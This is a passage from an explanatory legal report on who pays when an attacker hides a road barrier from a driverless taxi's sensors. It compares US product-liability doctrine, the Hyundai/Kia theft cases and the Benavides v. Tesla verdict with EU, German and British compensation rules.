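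Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Their rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower. Hitting a hidden barrier is a single-vehicle crash unless another car is involved, so successful attacks of that kind can't have been common. The data doesn't identify attacks, so a few could still be among the 64 crashes.

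Cleaning the data for a safety comparison can also remove signs of fraud. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the IIHS researchers classed the crash as one that people would probably not report to the police. That is reasonable for a comparison with human drivers, but an insurance investigator might want to examine those cases.

The 2025 order fixed some of these problems by ending most duplicate reports and raising the damage threshold. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the order for doing little about companies that underreport. The order leaves mileage figures voluntary, but California now requires them every quarter from companies that run commercial services there. The first were due by September 30, 2026.

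Attacks that don't cause a crash are even harder to trace. If a mirror made ten taxis brake at the same corner before another driver hit one, the ten stops would be strong evidence that something at that corner was wrong. But the federal order covers only crashes, and California collects monthly reports of braking events from test fleets but not from commercial ones, so the pattern might exist only in the company's own logs.

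## When is a manufacturer liable under US law for a crash an attacker set off?

Even if an attacker covered the barrier, the injured passenger could still hold the taxi's manufacturer liable by showing that it owed her a duty, that the design was defective and that the defect helped cause her injury. The jury might assign part of the blame to the attacker, and in some states she could not collect the attacker's share of the damages from the manufacturer. Product liability law is mostly state law, so the same crash can lead to different results in different states.

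No US court seems to have ruled on an attack that hid an obstacle from a car's sensors. The closest cases concern Kia and Hyundai cars that were unusually easy to steal, cars that researchers had hacked, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

### Duty to the victims of a crime

A manufacturer must take reasonable care toward people its products could foreseeably hurt, including passengers and other road users. It can still argue that this duty doesn't cover harm done by criminals, because American courts generally don't require one person to protect another from crime unless the two have a special relationship, such as a hotel and its guest.

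Hyundai and Kia used this argument against cities that sued them over a wave of car thefts. For about a decade, the companies had sold millions of cars without an engine immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument under Ohio and Wisconsin law in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). Two of the three judges reasoned that the cities were challenging the companies' own conduct in designing and selling the cars, so the claims did not require a special relationship. The ruling is not binding precedent.

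The question is still open in New York. The Ninth Circuit asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, to answer it, and the court agreed to consider it in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). Business groups had argued in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024) that nobody has a duty to prevent a crime merely because it was foreseeable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on April 3, 2026, so it ended before the court answered.

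The third Ninth Circuit judge would have dismissed the cities' negligence claims for a different reason. A federal standard on theft protection deliberately lets carmakers choose how to comply, and in her view a state court can't remove that choice by requiring immobilizers. The manufacturer of a driverless taxi can't easily use this argument yet, because no federal standard covers how well the driving system must detect obstacles. It might be able to if NHTSA adopted a standard that deliberately left the choice of sensors open.

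### Two tests for a defective design

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, and most other states use one or both in some form. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal in the Autopilot case, sets them out:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
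- Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and show that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

The first test seems to favor the taxi passenger, because she was using the taxi as intended and most people would expect a driverless car to avoid a concrete barrier. The manufacturer would reply that ordinary people have no expectations about how a lidar responds to cloth that absorbs its light. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar objection in Soule v. General Motors (1994), where it limited the test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors might be able to judge the barrier crash that way if the cover was plainly visible in the headlights, but they might struggle if the dispute was about the strength of the lidar's echo.

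The risk-utility test requires more evidence. The passenger has to propose a particular design, not just better sensors, and show that it was practical. MirrorGuard would not help her, since it only removes phantoms. Her experts might instead propose a thermal camera, a shared record of where the fleet last detected barriers, or software that slows the car when the camera reports an obstacle and the lidar doesn't. The manufacturer can point to drawbacks of each proposal, such as more false stops.

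In Florida, both tests depend on what engineers knew when the manufacturer made the product. A defence that researchers published in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the manufacturer of a taxi built in 2024.

### When does the law require a $20 fix?

The risk-utility test resembles a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave for negligence in 1947. A precaution is worth requiring when it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

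B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $20 part in each car would prevent a crash costing $5 million. If the chance of that crash over the car's life is one in ten million, the expected loss is 50 cents per car, and leaving out the part is reasonable. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $50, and a design without the part is probably defective.

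A real fix usually prevents only some of the crashes and may cause others. The table uses the same invented crash and the same $20 part.

| Chance of the crash per car | Share of crashes prevented | Loss avoided per car | Part plus any new crashes, per car | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | $0.50 | $20 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | $50 | $20 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | $15 | $20 | No |
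| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | $50 | $20 + $35 = $55 | No |

In the last row, the fix causes $35 worth of rear-end crashes by making the car brake when nothing is there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this point about Tesla in its brief, arguing that a car that braked automatically for hazards outside the lane would also have braked more often for hazards that didn't exist.

The probability of an attack is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody has recorded a hiding attack on a robotaxi in ordinary traffic, so a manufacturer could argue that the probability is close to zero. The passenger's best reply is that her proposed fix would also protect against obstacles that are dark by accident, such as a black trailer or a strip of tyre. If the chance of an attack is one in ten million but the chance of an accidental crash of the same kind is one in 100,000, the part is worth its $20 even without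 any attacks.

In the theft cases, whether an immobilizer was worth its cost depends on which losses the court counts. The victims put that cost at about $170 per car. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023) reports that several hundred insurers sought more than $1 billion over 14.3 million cars, or about $70 per car. The immobilizer is worth its cost only if uninsured losses, injuries, deaths and police time add at least another $100 per car. They may well do so, but nobody could establish that from the insurance claims alone.

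### Research papers and past attacks as warnings

A manufacturer has to guard against risks it could reasonably foresee. *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RAND, examines who might be liable when criminals hack self-driving cars. It concludes that existing law could handle most such claims and that manufacturers might be liable for crimes by hackers. Much would depend on whether someone had exploited the weakness before and the manufacturer knew about it. The study therefore advises manufacturers to follow reports of attacks and take precautions against similar ones.

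RAND's examples involve hackers who get into a computer, but courts would ask the same question about an attacker who puts a cloth at the roadside. A record of earlier attacks affects both sides of Hand's formula. It raises the probability of harm that a reasonable manufacturer would have estimated, and it may have prompted engineers to develop a cheaper fix.

At least in Ohio, published experiments can also help show what a manufacturer should have known. Bloomekatz (2025), in *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al*, wrote for a two-to-one majority of a federal appeals court that Ohio expects a manufacturer to be an expert on its own product. Claimants can use research literature, general industry knowledge and statistics as evidence. The taxi passenger could cite research on hiding obstacles from lidar dating back to 2019. The researchers who hid a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h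 had also told developers before they published, which is closer to a direct warning. A manufacturer can fairly answer that an experiment shows an attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it will happen.

The date of each warning also matters. In 2022, a video showing how to steal the cars spread on social media and set off the "Kia Challenge", in which teenagers stole them for joyrides. Bloomekatz held that this craze could not help prove a design defect because it began years after the companies had made the cars. The craze did not excuse the companies either, since thefts were already rising and the companies could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the accidents would happen.

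It is less clear how this rule applies to a taxi whose software the manufacturer keeps replacing. The passenger would argue that each update is a new design decision, so the court should consider everything the manufacturer knew when it released the last update before the crash. If the manufacturer fixed the software after the crash, federal evidence rules would generally stop her from using the fix to prove that the old version was defective. She could still use it to show that a fix was feasible if the manufacturer disputed that.

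Knowing about a weakness doesn't make a manufacturer liable unless someone has been harmed. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued, saying they had paid too much for insecure cars. The federal appeals court in Chicago ended their case, Flynn v. FCA US, in 2022 because they had not shown any harm. Owners of Toyota, Ford and General Motors cars had lost a similar case, Cahen v. Toyota, in 2017. Nobody in either case had suffered a criminal hack, so the courts didn't have to decide whether a hacker's crime would relieve the manufacturer of liability. The taxi passenger has a broken wrist, so she can show harm.

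### When does a crime break the chain?

The passenger must first show that a better design would have made a difference. On the earlier figures, the taxi needs 54 metres to stop, and on a clear night a good lidar could detect a cover that reflects 1% of its light from 63 metres away. If the taxi hit a barrier with that cover, she could argue that its lidar was worse than others on the market or that its software reacted too slowly. If the cover reflected only 0.1%, no ordinary lidar would have detected it in time, and she would have to base her case on the cameras, the radar or the taxi's speed.

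The manufacturer would next argue that the attacker's crime is a superseding cause, which would free it from liability. The usual test is whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the crime. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, contains an important exception. If the chance that someone will commit the crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent, the crime isn't a superseding cause. For example, a company that sells a bank vault with a useless lock can't escape liability by arguing that a burglar caused the loss.

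The plaintiffs in Moshi relied on this reasoning. A 15-year-old stole a Kia and crashed it while fleeing police, killing Matthew Moshi. A 16-year-old stole a Hyundai and seriously injured another driver, Donald Strench. Neither victim had any connection with the stolen car. The complaints alleged that by 2015, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had immobilizers, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais, and that a thief with a USB cable could start a Kia or Hyundai without an immobilizer in under 90 seconds.

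The companies relied on two older Ohio decisions about owners who left their keys in the car. In both, the Ohio Supreme Court held that the owner was not liable when a thief drove badly and hurt someone. According to Courthouse News, the companies' lawyer argued that foreseeability in Ohio ends at the first criminal act.

Bloomekatz disagreed because Ohio law judges foreseeability from the defendant's position, and a carmaker knows far more about theft than a car owner does. The federal theft standard had existed since 1968, and its stated purpose includes preventing crashes by car thieves. When regulators adopted it, they cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. If crashes by thieves are among the risks that make a car without an immobilizer defective, a thief's crash does not end the manufacturer's liability.

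Judge Murphy, who dissented, thought that Ohio's Supreme Court had made a policy choice that didn't depend on what a particular defendant could foresee. He also argued that federal courts should not expand state law before the state's own courts do. The Ohio Supreme Court could still adopt his view. The majority decided only that the claims could go ahead if the facts were as the victims described them, not that either company was liable.

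The taxi passenger's case is stronger than Moshi's in two respects. The attacker's cover leads directly to the crash, whereas Moshi's death required both a theft and reckless driving. And the cover doesn't alter the car, which fails at what its manufacturer built it to do. Bloomekatz also cites Ohio decisions in which an elevator manufacturer could be liable even though a vandal had tampered with the elevator, and such tampering is closer to sabotage than car theft is.

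Her evidence of foreseeability is much weaker than the evidence against Kia and Hyundai. Plaintiffs in those cases could cite a federal standard that linked theft to crashes, decades of statistics, and the fact that nearly all competitors had adopted the fix. She can cite only research papers, and no known crash. A court might dismiss her claim if it asked whether the manufacturer should have foreseen this crime, but it would probably let a jury decide if it asked whether the manufacturer should have foreseen a barrier that returns almost no light. Her lawyer would therefore do better to present the case as one about dark obstacles.

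### A verdict without an attacker

In Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash that began with a driver's carelessness. The verdict shows how a jury may treat a driving system that fails to respond to an obstacle its sensors detected. Because the driver meant no harm, the case doesn't test the rules for crashes set off by a third party's crime.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a junction and hit a parked SUV at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the speed limit was 45 mph, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot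 Defects*.

The judge let the jury consider two alleged design defects: Tesla allowed drivers to switch on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and it did too little to make sure they were watching the road. The car had temporarily locked McGee out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, but he could restore it each time by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the victims said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

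Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but the judge found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). McGee had admitted driving unsafely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within moments, but for years Tesla said it didn't have the record. In 2024, a hacker working with the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's own computer, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data all along, and its lawyer called the company "clumsy". The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose,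 but she ordered it to repay what the victims had spent recovering it.

The recovered record helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected the SUV from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through the SUV. Tesla said this proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. At 62 mph, a car travels 170 feet in less than two seconds. Braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to about 27 mph.

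In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Clyde & Co put the total award at $329 million. That figure evidently includes McGee's share, since subtracting the punitive damages leaves $129 million, and 33% of that is $42.6 million.

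The verdict is not final. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. On November 9, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

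Even if the verdict survives, the taxi passenger could use only part of it. Much of the case concerned a driver whom Tesla had allegedly encouraged to rely too much on Autopilot. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, says in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the claim for punitive damages depended on Tesla's marketing. A Level 4 taxi has no driver for its manufacturer to mislead or blame. The recording is the most useful part for her, because the jury held Tesla partly responsible after learning that the car had detected what it hit.

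### Sharing the blame with a criminal

A jury would probably put most of the blame for the barrier crash on the attacker, because he caused it on purpose. State law determines whether that reduces what the manufacturer pays. Suppose the passenger has $100,000 in losses, with $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $60,000 in pain and suffering. The jury assigns 80% of the responsibility to the attacker and 20% to the manufacturer, and the police never find the attacker.

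| State rule | What the manufacturer pays |
|---|---|
| Each wrongdoer pays only its own share | $20,000 |
| The manufacturer pays all the financial losses but only its share of pain and suffering, as in California | $40,000 + $12,000 = $52,000 |
| The manufacturer pays for everything | $100,000 |

Under the last rule, the manufacturer is entitled to recover the attacker's $80,000 from him, but it can't collect if nobody can find him.

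Some states treat deliberate wrongdoers differently from careless ones when dividing fault. In Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a store reduce its liability for poor security by assigning fault to a gunman who had shot a customer in its car park. The court reasoned that a business shouldn't shift the loss to a criminal it had a duty to guard against. Florida has since changed the rule for claims against property owners, but a passenger could argue that the old rule still applies to manufacturers. If a court agreed, a manufacturer that shares the blame with an attacker might pay all of the compensation, rather than a portion like the third that Tesla paid when it shared the blame with a careless driver.

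Dividing the blame can also make a court more willing to hold the manufacturer liable. Bloomekatz notes that when Ohio's courts first protected owners who left their keys in the car from liability for a thief's crash, an owner found liable could have owed the victim's entire loss. Ohio has let juries divide damages for personal injury since 2003, which reduces that risk. The passenger may therefore find it easier to win in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its share, but she will collect less.

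### Would a careful human have hit the barrier?

What a human driver would have done affects both tests for a design defect, though it is not an explicit part of either. If a careful person would have noticed the cover and steered around it, the passenger can argue that the taxi was less safe than consumers expect. She can also argue that a practical alternative design existed, because a camera the taxi already had should be able to detect anything visible to a human eye.

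If the cover was matt black on an unlit road, the manufacturer can say that its car did no worse than a person. This is a good argument about what consumers expect, but it doesn't settle the risk-utility test. A $20 part that prevents $50 of harm is worth fitting even if no human could have avoided the crash. What the sensors recorded also matters, and the table gives a rough estimate of how strong her design claim would be in each case:

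| | A careful human would have seen the barrier | A careful human would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera or radar detected it, but the software drove on** | Strong | Fairly strong, because better use of existing data might have prevented the crash |
| **No sensor detected it** | Moderate, since the manufacturer must explain why its cameras missed something visible | Weak |

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman propose that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same standard of care as a human driver, and make the manufacturer responsible if the computer falls short. The passenger would then need to show only that a competent driver would have avoided the barrier. She would not have to pay engineering experts, who could easily cost more than she would recover for a broken wrist.

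Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argue in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) that once highly automated cars are common, manufacturers should pay for injuries that arise from driving them, whether or not anyone can prove a defect. Manufacturers can spread the cost across every car or ride, and only they can improve the driving system. If attacks caused one $1 million injury every 100 million miles, for instance, the cost would be one cent per mile.

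Manufacturers object that no design can resist every form of sabotage. Someone who drops a concrete block from a bridge can wreck any car, and a person determined to fool a sensor will look for whatever the latest defence doesn't cover. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes a Florida decision that a manufacturer is "not an insurer" of every injury its product causes, and warns that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding new safety features. Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

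The objection holds for the concrete block, since no reasonable alternative design would have helped, but it is less convincing when a cheap change would have defeated the attack. On the theft cases, OPB's *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles under a deal* (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. Under a settlement with US states, the companies agreed to add a cheap defence, a zinc sleeve that protects the ignition. A determined thief could still tow the car away, but that does not justify selling it without a working lock.

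The loss that manufacturers can spread is also limited. RAND's researchers warned that a large attack on many cars at once might be uninsurable and leave victims unpaid, and suggested that governments might have to support insurers. A weakness shared by a whole taxi fleet makes this a realistic concern, although a cloth on one barrier affects only the cars that pass it.

### The three claims from the barrier crash

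The passenger has the best claim, and she may not need to prove a defect to be paid. Many states hold taxi companies to a heightened duty of care toward passengers, so she could sue the operator for negligence if it had ignored warnings about the road or skipped maintenance. The operator's insurer might settle with her and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Hyundai and Kia argued that insurers who had collected premiums to cover theft could not fairly recover their losses from the carmakers, but the judge refused to dismiss the insurers' lawsuits on that ground.

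If she sues the manufacturer, she should win if the software ignored a barrier that a sensor had detected. She would probably lose if the sensors and a careful human would both have missed the barrier and her experts could not propose a better design. A jury would have to decide cases between these two. She might also sue the road authority if it had left the barrier without lights or reflectors. Government bodies are often immune from such claims, but RAND's researchers note that this immunity may not cover routine road maintenance.

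The driver behind can bring the same design claim, even though she never bought or rode in the taxi. Moshi, Strench and the victims in Benavides were also bystanders. The manufacturer would argue that she followed too closely, since she hit the taxi from behind. But the taxi stopped against the barrier almost at once, without braking. At 45 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 63 metres to stop. A driver who kept the usual two-second gap would have only 40 metres and would still hit the taxi at about 37 mph, so a jury might assign her little or no blame. In most states, any share of the blame would reduce her compensation, and a share of more than half would usually leave her with nothing.

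The accomplice should recover nothing if anyone can prove his role, because courts generally refuse to compensate people for injuries they suffer while committing a serious crime. He would also owe compensation to the passenger and the other driver, since people who plan a deliberate harm together are usually each liable for all of it. His car insurance probably wouldn't pay them, because these policies normally exclude crashes the insured caused on purpose. If nobody can connect him to the cover, he would be treated like any other driver with a neck injury, and the manufacturer's lawyers would have to argue instead that he was following too closely.

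## Who pays first in the European Union, Britain and China?

In Germany, Britain and China, the injured passenger can often get compensation without proving that anything was wrong with the taxi. She would normally claim from the taxi's insurer or operator. Whoever pays her can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. The companies still argue about the design, but she doesn't have to wait for the result.

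### Germany makes the keeper pay

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable for injuries that arise from operating it, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is whoever controls the vehicle's use and pays its running costs. Under a long lease, that is normally the customer rather than the owner. In the hidden-barrier example, the keeper is the taxi operator, and the leasing firm that owns the taxi would probably owe nothing. Keepers must carry insurance, and a victim can claim directly from the insurer.

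The main exception is force majeure. German courts reserve it for an outside event, caused by nature or by other people, that is so unusual that nobody could have foreseen or prevented it even with the greatest care. The insurer could argue that a stranger's laser-absorbing cover is such an event. But researchers have published experiments of this kind for years, and failing to detect an obstacle is an ordinary risk of running a driverless car. The passenger would probably win on this point, though no German court seems to have ruled on an attack like it.

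If nobody proves negligence, the keeper's liability for injuries is capped at €10 million per event when the car was driving itself, double the usual limit and far more than a broken wrist costs. The driver behind can also claim from the taxi's insurer, but the insurer may deduct a share because her own moving car contributed to the collision.

### What the new EU directive covers

The manufacturer's liability comes from a separate set of rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on strict product liability. It leaves national rules such as keeper liability in place. It also lets an insurer that has taken over a victim's rights bring the victim's claim, so a German motor insurer can use the directive against the manufacturer.

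The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The date was originally December 9, but the EU corrected it in May. The date of the crash doesn't matter, so the old rules cover a taxi that entered service in November 2026 even if it crashes in 2030. A software update might bring that taxi under the new rules, because under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied. A routine fix is unlikely to qualify, because the change normally has to be one that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment and that alters or increases the danger.

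EU law now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that develops a product for its own use. A taxi company that builds its own driving system can therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if it never sells a car. If a defective lidar caused the crash, the passenger can claim the full amount from either the lidar's maker or the manufacturer that built it into the taxi. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative.

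A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The recitals explain that "a person" here means the public at large, not one unusually cautious passenger. A court must consider foreseeable use, recalls and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and an automatic emergency brake seems similar.

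The manufacturer has some protection because a better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The passenger therefore can't win just by showing that a rival's lidar would have detected the cover. Official approval of the taxi is a weaker defence. Compliance with a legal requirement excuses the manufacturer only if the requirement caused the defect, and no rule requires a design that fails to detect dark barriers.

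A security weakness can be a defect under the Directive. A cloth at the roadside probably doesn't count as a cyberattack under UN cybersecurity rules, but the passenger can still rely on the Directive's general test, which covers any lack of safety that the public wouldn't accept.

### Does the attacker's guilt reduce the manufacturer's bill?

Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for all of it. The recitals apply this rule to someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article covers any act by a third party, including draping a cloth over a barrier. The 1985 directive contained the same basic rule, so the rule also protects passengers in older taxis.

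In the American version of this case, the manufacturer paid between a fifth and all of the passenger's losses, depending on the state. If her losses were €100,000 in an EU country, she could collect the full amount from the manufacturer, as long as national law compensates her pain and suffering. The manufacturer could then try to recover money from the attacker. Article 13 also makes it hard to argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

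But Article 13 doesn't make a product defective. If the taxi was as safe as the public could expect, its manufacturer owes nothing under the Directive, even if the attacker has disappeared and nobody else can pay. Both sides therefore have more at stake in whether the taxi was defective than they would in an American state where each wrongdoer pays only its share. If it was defective, the manufacturer would owe €100,000 under the Directive, compared with €20,000 in such a state.

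The victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the payment. If a court put 10% of the blame on the passenger for not wearing a seat belt, she might receive €90,000. The recitals also mention someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. That could affect the owner of a private car but not a taxi passenger, who has no control over the software. A court could refuse the accomplice's claim entirely because he helped cause the crash.

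### Proving a defect in software she can't inspect

The passenger still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive helps her more than the old rules did. Once her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. She might point out that the taxi hit a stationary barrier without braking, then ask for the sensor recording and the software's record of what it detected. The manufacturer may have to compile this material in a form that she and the judge can understand.

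The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence it should, or if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the recitals, a car without the recording equipment that the law requires breaks such a rule.

A court must also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction". The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. If a driverless taxi runs into a concrete barrier and nobody finds the cover, a judge might well treat the crash as a similar case. Evidence of the attack would make the malfunction less obvious, since the lidar may have worked as designed.

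If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the passenger can instead show only that a defect was likely, or that the defect was a likely cause of the crash, without explaining how the AI works. How much this presumption helps depends on the country. German courts normally require something close to certainty, so a passenger whose evidence made a defect 60% likely would ordinarily lose, but she could win with the presumption. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so it would add less there. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that no practical design would have detected the barrier.

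Germany's new law goes further than the Directive by letting courts order third parties, including suppliers, software providers and safety authorities, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The passenger could sue the taxi's manufacturer and obtain test results from the lidar's maker. An independent expert can examine source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the findings. A supplier that refuses to cooperate may face penalties, but the court doesn't presume from this that the taxi was defective.

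Denmark's draft law implementing the Directive lets courts order a company to create documents from information it already has, whereas Finland's would only control how the company presents existing evidence, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the requirement that a claimant's difficulty be "excessive". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is legal.

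### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the research. The defence is weak if a dark cloth caused the crash, because so many experiments have already been published, but it would be stronger if the crash involved a method that nobody had thought of.

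Even then, the defence might not last. The Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update its software, and knowledge that emerges during that period can defeat the defence. If a new attack appears in a research paper two years after a taxi enters service, the company could rely on the defence for a crash the week before publication, but probably not for one a year later. In Florida, the cut-off for such knowledge is the date of manufacture.

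The manufacturer also can't excuse itself by saying that the taxi was safe when it left the factory if the company later failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. According to the recitals, the Directive doesn't require companies to issue updates. A company may stop issuing them, but it remains liable for the consequences.

EU countries may drop the defence in some circumstances. Freeman and colleagues list nine that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of them don't allow it for particular products, such as certain medicines in Hungary. Finland's draft omits the defence, so a manufacturer there could be liable for a weakness that nobody knew about.

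### Which countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must pass by December 9, 2026. At least five have done so. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany published its law on October 27. Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, passed its law two days later, as it announced in *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*.

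Other member states will miss the directive's deadline. Sweden's bill would take effect on January 1, 2027, and its parliament scheduled the vote for November 25, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by December 4, according to the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

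If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, a passenger there generally can't enforce it against a private company. Judges would apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the Directive where the wording of that law allows. The passenger would keep the rule on third parties, which dates from 1985, but could lose the new presumptions and some of the help with evidence.

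### In Britain, the insurer pays and then sues

In Britain, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable to the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The section doesn't mention negligence or defects. The vehicle need only be part of the cause, and a chain of related collisions counts as one accident.

Both the passenger and the driver behind could therefore claim from the taxi's insurer. To reject their claims by blaming the attacker, the insurer would have to show that the taxi played no part in causing the crash, which would be hard because the taxi drove itself into a barrier.

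The victim's own carelessness reduces the payment as it would in an ordinary negligence claim. Under the Act, the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of a private car if the accident was entirely due to that person letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. The insurer must still pay anyone else who was hurt.

A policy may exclude or limit payment to an insured person whose injury results directly from prohibited software changes that they made or knew about. It may do the same if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still pays outside victims, and in some cases it can recover the money from the insured person responsible.

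After settling with the victim, the insurer can pursue anyone else who was liable to her, including the attacker and the manufacturer. To recover from the manufacturer, it has to prove a defect or negligence, just as she would have. Whether it sues depends on how much it expects to recover and what the case would cost. Suppose it has paid the victim £100,000, has a 30% chance of proving a defect, and would spend £50,000 on lawyers and experts. It would recover £30,000 on average, so it would lose money by suing. If it had paid the same amount to each of ten people injured through the same weakness, the expected recovery would be £300,000, and the case would be worth bringing even at several times the cost.

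The insurer may have even less reason to sue if it also covers the manufacturer, as Allianz Partners will for Waymo in London, because it could end up paying itself. If it didn't sue, the passenger would still have her money, but no court would decide whether the taxi was defective.

### How much of Britain's newer law is in force?

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles on an official government list. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to replace the list with an authorisation system in which a vehicle must pass a self-driving test and a company must answer for how the vehicle drives. Many of the 2024 Act's provisions were not yet in force in spring 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

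The government has been introducing the Act in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | The offence of tampering with a vehicle extends to self-driving equipment and its software |
| May 15, 2026 | Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services |
| January 7, 2027 | Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles |

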